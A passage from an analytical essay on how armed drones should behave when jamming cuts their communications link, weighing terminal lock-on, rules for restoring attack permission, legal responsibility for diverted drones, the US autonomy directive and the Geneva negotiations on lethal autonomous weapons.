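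The fifth premise is most convincing for air defence. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that requiring a human to approve every interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. An interceptor that aborted its attack whenever its link failed could let an attacking drone reach a city. An interceptor that continues without its link still needs a reliable way to avoid friendly and civilian aircraft.

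### The safe-zone objection

If jamming disarms a weapon, the enemy has a strong reason to jam constantly. A headquarters with a jammer on its roof would be safe from any drone that needs its operator's approval to attack. Letting the weapon continue without the link would remove that incentive.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, replied to this objection in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Oktenli expects the enemy to jam, but does not think this justifies leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged, meaning the actions that its software may carry out without new human input. Oktenli argues that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and navigation as well as its communications, and that giving the weapon full authority on poor evidence "converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating those attacks.

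Oktenli proposes that designers decide before the mission what a weapon may still do when its link fails. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, sense, track a target, change position or relay data. A drone that follows a command vehicle through a jammed area can attack as soon as its operator regains contact and approves. Jamming then only delays the attack, though the delay may be long enough for the vehicle to escape.

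Terminal lock-on therefore makes the safe zone less useful to the enemy but doesn't eliminate it. The zone's size depends on the range and number of the jammers. A portable jammer with a range of 300 metres covers about 0.28 square kilometres, so protecting a strip 10 kilometres long and 1 kilometre deep would take at least 36 of them, all running continuously. Far fewer could protect a handful of valuable targets, but a pilot who marks one of those targets from 500 metres away can still hit it with terminal lock-on.

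A jammer that never switches off also reveals its position, so artillery, a fibre-optic drone or a weapon that homes in on its signal could attack it. Oktenli's proposal could allow the homing weapon, because it would still permit attacks on some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors support the identification. The safe zone would then mainly protect targets that no operator can mark from outside, such as vehicles moving deep inside a large jammed area.

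### Removing permissions quickly and restoring them slowly

Oktenli is more concerned with what happens when conditions improve. Suppose a loitering munition loses its link and reliable satellite navigation while smoke obscures its camera, and it correctly loses permission to attack. The link then briefly returns, or the camera holds a target steady for a few seconds. If the software handles recovery by reversing the steps it took during the failure, the munition can immediately regain full permission on very little evidence.

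Oktenli's rule is to remove permission as soon as a necessary condition fails, but restore it only after valid evidence has lasted for some time, independent evidence has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. For example, one clean video frame should not restore permission after 30 seconds of corrupted ones. A mission might require more than one of these conditions for restoring permission.

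This is based on hysteresis, the engineering principle of using different conditions to switch something off and back on. A thermostat that turned a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly when the temperature was near 20. If it turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, small changes have no effect. A weapon that needs 80 percent confidence in a target would also switch back and forth if its score kept moving between 78 and 82, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

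For a weapon, restoring permission to attack too early is also worse than restoring it too late, because the weapon may kill the wrong people, whereas a delay makes the force miss an attack that it may be able to try again. Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of killing the wrong people, unless a single false signal can fool every check.

Restored permission should also lapse if the evidence behind it changes, for example if the drone switches to a different truck or its calculated position changes. Oktenli wants testers to record a weapon's permissions throughout an electronic attack and check whether short bursts of interference can cause permissions to be restored too early. The recovery rule would vary by mission, since a short-range defence against a mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition searching near civilians.

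Slow recovery has a drawback that Oktenli does not address. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean evidence, the enemy can keep it disarmed with a one-second burst every 25 seconds. The jammer would be on only 4 percent of the time, which would make the safe zone easier to maintain and the jammer harder to find. Fresh operator approval could avoid this problem, because the link would work in the 24-second gaps. A human who had seen a clear picture could approve an attack within one of them.

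### Preset exceptions

In *Navigating the Minefield*, a fellowship paper at Duke University, US Army colonel R. Ryan Bell (2025) argues for a stricter default, under which a weapon that has lost all communication should generally not attack. He would allow exceptions for specific situations that commanders have examined before deployment and programmed into the weapon. The weapon would need tight limits on area and time, and a fail-safe such as returning to base or deactivating itself. The commander would take on more responsibility for ensuring that its attacks were lawful.

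Bell would give weapons more freedom in large-scale combat, where soldiers are easier to distinguish from civilians, and less in crowded cities. His exceptions are still fairly open, because he doesn't say how long a weapon could search or how accurate it would have to be. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, give a more concrete example of a preset rule. A commander might let machines attack armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A weapon that had lost its link could not attack anything within that distance of one.

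Bell's limits and Oktenli's rule guard against different failures. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes. If smoke blinds the drone's camera after two minutes, it is still within Bell's limits on area and time, but would lose permission to attack under Oktenli's rule. If the camera still works after ten minutes, its evidence may satisfy Oktenli's rule, but Bell's time limit has expired. A force could apply both, and would need to if it expected jamming to last.

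### An enemy without the same rules

Petraeus, a retired American general, and Flanagan make the strongest version of the competitive argument, predicting that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They write that both armies' machines in Ukraine increasingly switch to onboard programming when jamming cuts their links, and continue until the link returns or the mission ends.

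The fear that an enemy will not accept the same rules is reasonable. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that human control was a priority for many countries and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Russia, China, Israel and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI.

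Bell's history of submarine warfare also shows how countries abandon restraint under pressure. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915. The United States, which had supported rules against this, did the same to Japan in the Second World War. But dropping the rules did not reliably lead to victory. Germany's return to unrestricted attacks in 1917 helped bring the United States into the war against it.

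In Petraeus and Flanagan's main example from Ukraine, people controlled the machines throughout, so it does not show that human approval loses battles. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed machines, and infantry later took ground that they still held in March 2026. The brigade lost no machines to jamming because it planned carefully and kept its communications disciplined. Petraeus and Flanagan expect future formations to coordinate much faster without people, but that is an argument about speed rather than jamming. They also want humans to keep some decisions, such as when to escalate.

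Better evidence would come from comparing drones that differ only in lost-link behaviour. One group would stop, another would use terminal lock-on and a third would search freely. Testers would fly them against the same kinds of target, under the same jamming and with decoys present, and count hits and wrongful strikes. The trial would have to last long enough for the defenders to adapt. A higher hit rate alone would not establish a military advantage, which also depends on what the extra hits achieve. No public study of the war in Ukraine makes this comparison.

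Jajcay's record, in which enemy jamming brought down 31 of every 100 flights, allows a rough estimate of how much of the advantage lock-on already captures. Suppose lock-on saves the jammed drones that were close enough for a pilot to mark a target, and that these hit about 62 percent of the time, as often as drones that were never jammed. The other jammed drones then switch to free search, which hits 40 percent of the time without decoys or 10 percent with them, as in the 100-sortie model.

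| Share of jammed drones that lock-on can rescue | Extra hits from lock-on | Further hits from free search, without decoys | Further hits from free search, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 14 | 3 | 1 |

If lock-on can rescue half of the jammed drones, it provides about 60 percent of the possible gain without decoys and 86 percent with them. If it can rescue only a quarter, free search adds more hits unless the enemy uses decoys. A force could better estimate the share that lock-on can rescue by recording how far each drone was from its target when its link failed. Lock-on would probably provide less of the gain at long range, where a drone may lose contact well before anyone can see a target.

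Armies' choices so far also suggest that lock-on provides much of the benefit. The Cipher Brief reports that most systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the final approach rather than to choose targets. Given Russia's stated priorities, concern for human control is unlikely to explain its caution about letting software choose targets. The software may not be reliable enough yet, in which case Russia's choices are weak evidence of what better software could do.

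Bell responds to the competitive argument by saying that autonomy without strict safeguards could itself be a disadvantage, because the weapons might be unpredictable and easy to spoof. Petraeus and Flanagan give some support for this concern, reporting that China's armed forces have published doctrine on attacking an enemy's AI by corrupting its data, disrupting its algorithms and using electronic warfare. A country that makes its weapons autonomous to keep up with China would therefore be relying on software that China is preparing to attack.

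### Who is responsible when jamming diverts a weapon

A jammed weapon may hit civilians whom neither side meant to harm. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, examines this problem in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute at West Point. In his scenario, one state sends GPS-guided attack drones at an enemy's military headquarters. The defender jams GPS across the area, and one drone veers into an apartment building and kills civilians. The scenario concerns satellite navigation, but a drone that crashes after losing its control link raises much the same problem.

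Nijs argues that the attacker has not unlawfully targeted civilians, because it aimed at a headquarters and the legality of its decision depends on what it could know beforehand. The harder issue is whether the defender's jamming is an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. If it is, the defender must weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions in choosing how to stop the drones. If not, only more general duties apply, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

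The legal scholar Boothby considers such jamming a way of parrying the enemy's violence, and therefore not an attack unless the defender directs the weapon at a target the defender has chosen. Nijs disagrees, because a defender who jams explosive drones can foresee that some will crash. Nijs has the better argument when the drones are over a city, since the people below face the same danger whether or not the defender chose where the drones would fall.

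Treating jamming as an attack would not make it unlawful. The defender is aiming at the drones, which are military targets, so any civilian deaths count as incidental harm. The defender must not jam if it expects this harm to be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the drones. If the drones might have backup navigation, that advantage is less certain and justifies less harm. Where guns or lasers would be practical and put fewer civilians at risk, the defender may have to use those instead.

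The attacker has duties too. If it knows about the jamming, it must allow for a lower chance of hitting the headquarters, which reduces the civilian harm it can justify. Nijs thinks the attacker need not count harm caused by the defender's jamming, just as it would not count harm from debris after the defender shot a drone down. But it may have to make its drones resistant to known interference, for instance by adding a second form of navigation. The residents of the apartment building could still die even if neither side broke the law.

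How far the comparison with falling debris holds depends on what the drone does when it loses its link. If jamming makes a drone crash, the defender has helped to determine where it lands. But if the attacker programmed the drone to look for another target after losing its link, that software determines what it hits, and an attacker who expected jamming could not easily blame any resulting deaths on the jammer. Even so, a defender who knows that jamming will make the drones search for targets over its own town may need to consider shooting them down before they arrive.

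In 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into countries outside the war. One hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing Ukraine's drones to divert them into the Baltic states (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). In June, French fighters shot down another drone after what Latvia's armed forces described as Russian electromagnetic warfare (Xinhua, 2026, *1st foreign drone downed in Latvia*). One night in November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace and set off warnings to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). There were no reports of injuries.

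On Nijs's analysis, Russia's responsibility would depend partly on whether it chose where the drones went. Deliberately steering one into a civilian depot would be an attack on the depot. But false signals can push a drone off course without giving the sender control over where it lands, and the impact alone is not enough to tell which happened. In either case, a drone would be less likely to hit the depot if it abandoned its attack when its camera and satellite receiver gave different positions.

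## How United States rules treat lost communications

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the human-in-the-loop requirement that the jamming argument attacks. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, but the Congressional Research Service uses it to explain the directive's categories.

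The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Human judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander can make those decisions before launch, much as Horowitz argues, so American policy does not rule out a weapon that attacks after jamming has cut off its operator. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

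### What counts as an operator's selection

The directive is more lenient towards semi-autonomous weapons. A drone with terminal lock-on still counts as semi-autonomous if it loses its link after the operator has marked a target, such as a truck.

A munition that locks on after launch has a seeker, a sensor that may start looking for the target only near the end of the flight. The directive calls the area the seeker can then search its "acquisition basket". It classes the munition as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only the targets an operator selected. Users can therefore meet the definition through careful aim and timing, without a live link to the munition.

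The longer a weapon without a link takes to reach a moving target, the more likely it is to attack something else. Suppose a reconnaissance crew finds a column of tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour, and a drone with no working link flies out to attack it. After a two-minute flight, the column will have moved 1 kilometre. After 40 minutes, it could be 20 kilometres away, and the seeker may find different vehicles. The directive sets no minimum probability of attacking the intended target and no maximum delay, so a crew could claim to have maximised that probability when it was still low.

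Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, an operator may select individual targets or a "specific target group", defined as a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank. An operator could therefore select six tanks just found in a valley, but not "any T-72 in the valley". Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new one (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). A drone that searches for targets after jamming cuts its link usually works from a list of vehicle types, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under this definition.

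### The 2012 clause on lost communications

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* addressed jamming directly by requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A weapon that lost contact could therefore still lock on to a previously selected target in the final phase of its attack, but could not search for new targets to attack on its own.

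The 2023 version drops that sentence. The corresponding paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special review by senior officials, but only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that waits for approval while its link works and searches for its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review. Scharre's commentary points out the new wording about modes but does not mention the deleted sentence. He set out to comment only on the most significant changes, so he probably did not think the deletion was one of them.

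He may be right about a drone designed to search when jammed. Senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the 2012 clause, and such a drone now needs approval from much the same offices.

The deletion matters more for a weapon that switches targets by mistake. If a drone's tracker jumps from a marked truck to the next one in a convoy, the drone attacks a target nobody selected, though its designers never intended an autonomous mode. The 2012 clause required designers to prevent this when communications failed. The 2023 version covers such errors only through general rules on testing and failure, even though an operator whose link is jammed cannot correct them. Restoring the old sentence would close this gap without affecting terminal lock-on.

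### When a weapon must stop or ask

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it must end the attack. The 2012 version required only a time limit. Scharre concludes from the added geographic limit that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

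Losing the link triggers this duty only if a working link is one of the limits people have set for the weapon. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to search 5 kilometres of road for 20 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after four. The drone is still within its limits, so it may go on searching and attacking for another 16 minutes. If the commander had also required a working link, the drone would have had to stop.

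Spoofing can defeat an area limit but not an onboard clock, so a commander who expects electronic warfare should rely more on a short time limit than on a small area.

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will obey these limits, whereas the 2012 version required measures to "ensure" it. Scharre and Human Rights Watch (2023) regard the new wording as weaker. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. However, the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

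### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The Congressional Research Service says this review also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts those without an autonomous mode.

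The officials check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that its developers plan realistic tests that include enemy action. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

An approved weapon needs a new review if factors such as the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. This makes sense against an enemy who adapts, but it could be slow. If Russian troops introduced a new kind of decoy every month, officials could hardly repeat the review each time. They could approve a weapon against a broad range of countermeasures from the start, but they would then know less about how it performs against each one.

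#### Exceptions to the review

Some defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from mass or very fast attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, and an operator must supervise them. The 2012 version exempted them only if people were present at the weapon's location. Scharre points out that those people could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be in a different place from its operator, connected through a network.

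This creates a problem when the enemy jams that network. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator stop it even during a failure, and it lists jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a distant gun that keeps choosing targets after its operator loses contact would not qualify for the exemption. An interceptor drone locked on to an aircraft its operator had selected would count as semi-autonomous, so it would not need the exemption.

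The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version required three officials to request a waiver together, but the 2023 version lets any one of four request it. Heavy jamming in a major war could easily count as an urgent need, so a waiver is a likely route to the kind of exception that supporters of the jamming argument want. The 2012 version also said that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this, though another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

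Little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 an official refused to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had still disclosed little about how it applied the directive, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would persuade officials to approve a drone that searches for targets after losing its link.

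### Three drones under the directive

The directive would treat the following drones very differently, even if they had the same frame, motors and explosive.

| Drone | Category | Senior review | What it may do after losing its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand until impact | Probably outside the directive | No | The directive sets no rule |
| Terminal lock-on | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode | Finish an attack on a target already marked |
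| Free search after link loss | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless waived | Search and attack within its approved limits |

The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. A fibre-optic FPV drone closely resembles a wire-guided missile, so it is probably exempt. A radio-controlled FPV drone that an operator steers to impact is probably exempt too. Neither drone can choose a target when its link breaks, but it can come down in a dangerous place, and the directive does not address that risk for such weapons.

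Terminal lock-on is straightforward as long as the drone stays with the marked target. If its designers program it to attack the nearest similar vehicle after losing the marked one, they have arguably given it an autonomous mode, and it should go through senior review. Harm to an ambulance beside the marked truck counts as an "unintended engagement" only if the collateral damage exceeds what the law, the force's rules and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch worries that the 2023 definition covers attacks on the wrong target better than unintended harm from attacks on the intended target, although the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

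The third drone needs review even if an operator controls it nearly all the time, because the directive covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Units cannot avoid review by changing a weapon in the field, because senior commanders must ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without specific approval. An American unit would need that approval to install free-search software on its lock-on drones, even if jamming became severe.

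Breaking Defense reported that the directive does not cover early science and technology work, including field experiments. But the directive's definition of fielding includes placing a prototype into operational use. American forces would therefore need approval or a waiver even to send free-search prototypes against real targets, as Russia appears to have done with small test groups of V2Us.

### Attacks on the link and on the software

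The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures from all these causes, and test weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A developer could not meet these requirements by showing that a drone keeps attacking under jamming if a few plywood decoy tanks would then fool it.

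The 2023 directive's wording also fits jamming slightly better. The 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes hijacking. The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which a jammer can do without taking control. Human Rights Watch criticises the removal of the word "control" elsewhere in the directive, because it thinks human control should be the standard. That objection is reasonable, but the new wording in this passage covers more kinds of attack.

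The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon therefore does not have to stop whenever a failure is possible, and the directive leaves reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

In the 100-sortie model, letting a jammed drone choose for itself produced far fewer additional hits per wrongful strike after the enemy adapted. Under the directive, a reviewer could approve the drone in both situations, reject it in both, or approve it only before the enemy adapted. Reviewers could also attach conditions, such as Oktenli's rule for restoring permission slowly, but nothing requires them to.

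Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Some flexibility is hard to avoid in a policy that covers both a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone searching a road. But the Pentagon could still publish its standards for particular situations, such as how long a drone may search without contact where civilians are present.

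### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3. In early December, the 2023 version was still the latest publicly available. If the Pentagon has changed the directive privately, a 2023 law requires it to inform the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

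The memorandum does not mention jamming or lost communications, and its general policies have differing implications for them. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could be a reason to shorten the senior review. It also directs them to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. This seems aimed mainly at suppliers, since the suggested remedy is contract clauses. But when applied to drones, it favours weapons that need no communications link, because jamming can disable the others.

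But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that for a drone that has lost contact. Whoever rewrites the directive will have to decide whether control before launch is enough, or whether a weapon should be allowed to do less when nobody can correct it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent the Pentagon six questions about the update a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent attacks on friendly troops and harm to civilians, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm".

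An enemy could use a decoy to provoke a wrongful strike, which is a more serious threat than an ordinary decoy. Suppose American drones operate from an allied country, and an enemy places a dummy rocket launcher beside a village there and jams the area. If a drone loses its link, attacks the dummy and kills villagers, that one strike might lead the host government to close its bases to American forces or forbid them to fly over its territory. The 100-sortie model leaves this out because it treats wrongful strikes as accidents that occur at a fixed rate. Terminal lock-on gives the enemy less opportunity, since an operator has to see and mark the dummy first, but the operator could still be fooled.

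Although Gallego did not ask what a weapon should do when its link fails, an answer to his question about manipulation would have to cover this, because jamming cuts off the person most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Congress could also write its own rules. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved some. Both chambers would have to pass the same text for the rules to become law, and the Pentagon could then no longer change them by rewriting its directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in April for a law of this kind, with a minimum time for a human decision.

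The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. The command is meant to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

#### The dispute over definitions

Just Security advises the Pentagon to keep the directive's definitions, which depend on who selects the target rather than on the machine's sophistication, and to make them more precise. For jamming, the most useful improvement would be to the rule on munitions that lock on after launch. The Pentagon could specify how recently an operator must have seen the target, or how confident the crew must be that the seeker will find nothing else.

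CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* uses a much stricter definition of full autonomy, which requires a machine to make its own plan. This definition is useful for comparing what different machines can do, but it would work poorly as a test for which weapons need senior review. A drone that searches a road for tanks after losing its link might not meet the definition, because it cannot plan its own mission, but it would still choose whom to attack while nobody could stop it.

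## How the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons treat lost communications

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces. The main attempt to write rules for all countries is in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as states negotiated. The group adopted a final report on September 4, 2026.

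The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention jamming, spoofing or lost communications, so its treatment of a weapon that has lost its link depends on its definition of an autonomous weapon and its clause about human control.

### Which drones the definition covers

The December draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if an operator had set "the parameters of the target(s)". Under the draft, a drone that looks for tanks after losing its link was therefore an autonomous weapon, even if its crew had told it to do so.

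The adopted definition is similar. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by "a human being operating the system". Hours before the group adopted it, in den Bosch stated for the record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

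On this reading, a drone that uses terminal lock-on while connected but searches freely when jammed is an autonomous weapon on every flight, even when the link never fails. A force could not claim that it had launched an ordinary piloted drone that became autonomous because the enemy jammed it.

A drone that can only follow a target its pilot has marked falls outside the Geneva definition, because the pilot identified and selected the target. A drone whose tracker sometimes jumps to a neighbouring truck is harder to classify. The American directive exempts a weapon from senior review if no mode is "intended" to be autonomous, but the Geneva definition does not depend on intent. Someone could argue that such a drone is capable of selecting a target, or that a tracking error is a failure and not a capability, and the chair's explanation does not settle which is right.

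In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which objects to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. This closely follows the American distinction between six tanks found in a valley and any tank of that model.

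In another United Nations transcript, some delegations agreed with the ICRC that the phrase should be "group of specific targets". Suppose a pilot marks a convoy of six trucks, then loses the link to the drone, which hits the fourth truck. Under the adopted phrase, the drone has attacked a member of a group that a human chose. The ICRC's phrase would arguably have required the pilot to pick out each truck. This stricter wording would also more clearly exclude a bus that joined the convoy after the link failed, because the pilot could not have picked it out.

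The definition may also cover networks that work differently when jammed. According to EJIL: Talk!, one part of a network may identify a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change with circumstances. If jamming cuts off the command post where people normally confirm targets and a drone takes over that job, the network was already capable of attacking without those people before the jamming.

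### What the control clause requires

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft lists measures that states "should" take to provide this judgement and control. The right-hand column of this table shows how those measures apply to a free-search drone that has lost its link.

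| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | A commander can make the assessment before launch |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | It may carry on until it reaches a limit |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | It may not widen its own search or add new kinds of target |
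| Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism | A timer is enough |
| A defined perimeter and use only against military objects | It must know where it is, even if the enemy spoofs its navigation |

None of these measures requires a live link. The one on mission parameters restricts a jammed drone most, because it allows the drone to do less without an operator than with one. If the drone finds nothing on its 5 kilometres of road, a connected operator could send it on to the next 5, but a jammed drone would have to stop at the boundary. However, the measure probably would not prevent a drone from switching to free search when its link fails if a commander had authorised that before launch.

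The limits on time and area are also undemanding. The ICRC told the group that these limits set no maximum duration or area. A state could let a drone search 500 square kilometres for six hours and still say that it had set limits. The limit on engagements would be useful for a reusable drone. A drone carrying six bombs with permission for two attacks would have to stop after the second unless someone renewed the permission.

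The December draft does not settle how "context-appropriate" applies to jamming. A commander might argue that less control is appropriate under heavy jamming. A critic could reply that an enemy who jams will probably use decoys too, so the same context calls for a shorter search or a different weapon.

Another clause bans the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Electronic warfare makes this ban more likely to apply, because a commander who knows that the enemy is using spoofing and decoys near a village will find it difficult to anticipate what a free-search drone will hit. The ban applies whether or not anyone can communicate with the drone, so jamming does not excuse the commander from it.

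The ban would be more useful if the text required states to test weapons against an adversary. The December draft recommends realistic simulations, and the July 2026 draft called for tests in realistic and variable environments, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the December draft contains nothing like the American requirement to test against adversaries who adapt, so a drone could pass a simulation that had realistic weather, terrain and traffic but no decoys.

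The December draft mentions countermeasures only in a clause that lets states keep prohibited autonomous weapons for training and developing defences. For example, a state might keep a few banned free-search drones to test which decoys fool them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants called this a loophole. In den Bosch replied that the clause came from the treaty on cluster munitions, but one participant objected that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. Without those duties, other states would find it hard to tell weapons kept for testing from a small arsenal.

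### The argument over constant control

The July draft stated that human judgment and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. At the final session, Robert in den Bosch proposed new wording that said people exercise control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" from an attack's expected effects that it will be lawful. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition, records how states responded.

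Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible for an air-defence system with only seconds to respond. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both objections would apply even if the communications link were never jammed or lost.

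Norway supported the idea behind Ireland's wording but denied that it required constant control. In its view, whenever the law requires a new judgment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that time. Suppose a drone has permission to search a road for 20 minutes, and after eight minutes a reconnaissance crew sees refugees walking onto the road. The commander should reconsider the attack, but jamming blocks any order to the drone. On Norway's reading, the force should not have used a weapon that it could not reach and could not rely on to stop by itself.

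Pakistan identified the weakness in the chair's wording, which a state could satisfy by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander whose drone is jammed may have taken great care and still have no capacity to stop it.

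Sri Lanka came closest to requiring a live link. It called the word "indirect" a legal loophole, asked for real-time control, and warned that militaries could invoke "operational context" to lower the standard. But it also recognised the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at compromise. Its warning applies well to jamming, which a military could cite as operational context almost daily in a war like Ukraine's.

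The chair's change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" caused a separate dispute. Pakistan feared that the new order would allow a machine to be described as controlling itself. Finland had said in the same debate that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack. Such software might be valuable when the link is down, but under the new wording a state could present it as a form of control in its own right.

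The final report kept the new order. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated that references to "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the final text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. No delegation challenged this reading in the recorded meeting, but that does not make it binding on anyone else.

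### The positions of the main military powers

The United States resisted the word "control". In March it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. In September it responded to Ireland's concern that a long time could pass between a human judgment and the strike by suggesting measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. It added that such measures were "at times not feasible".

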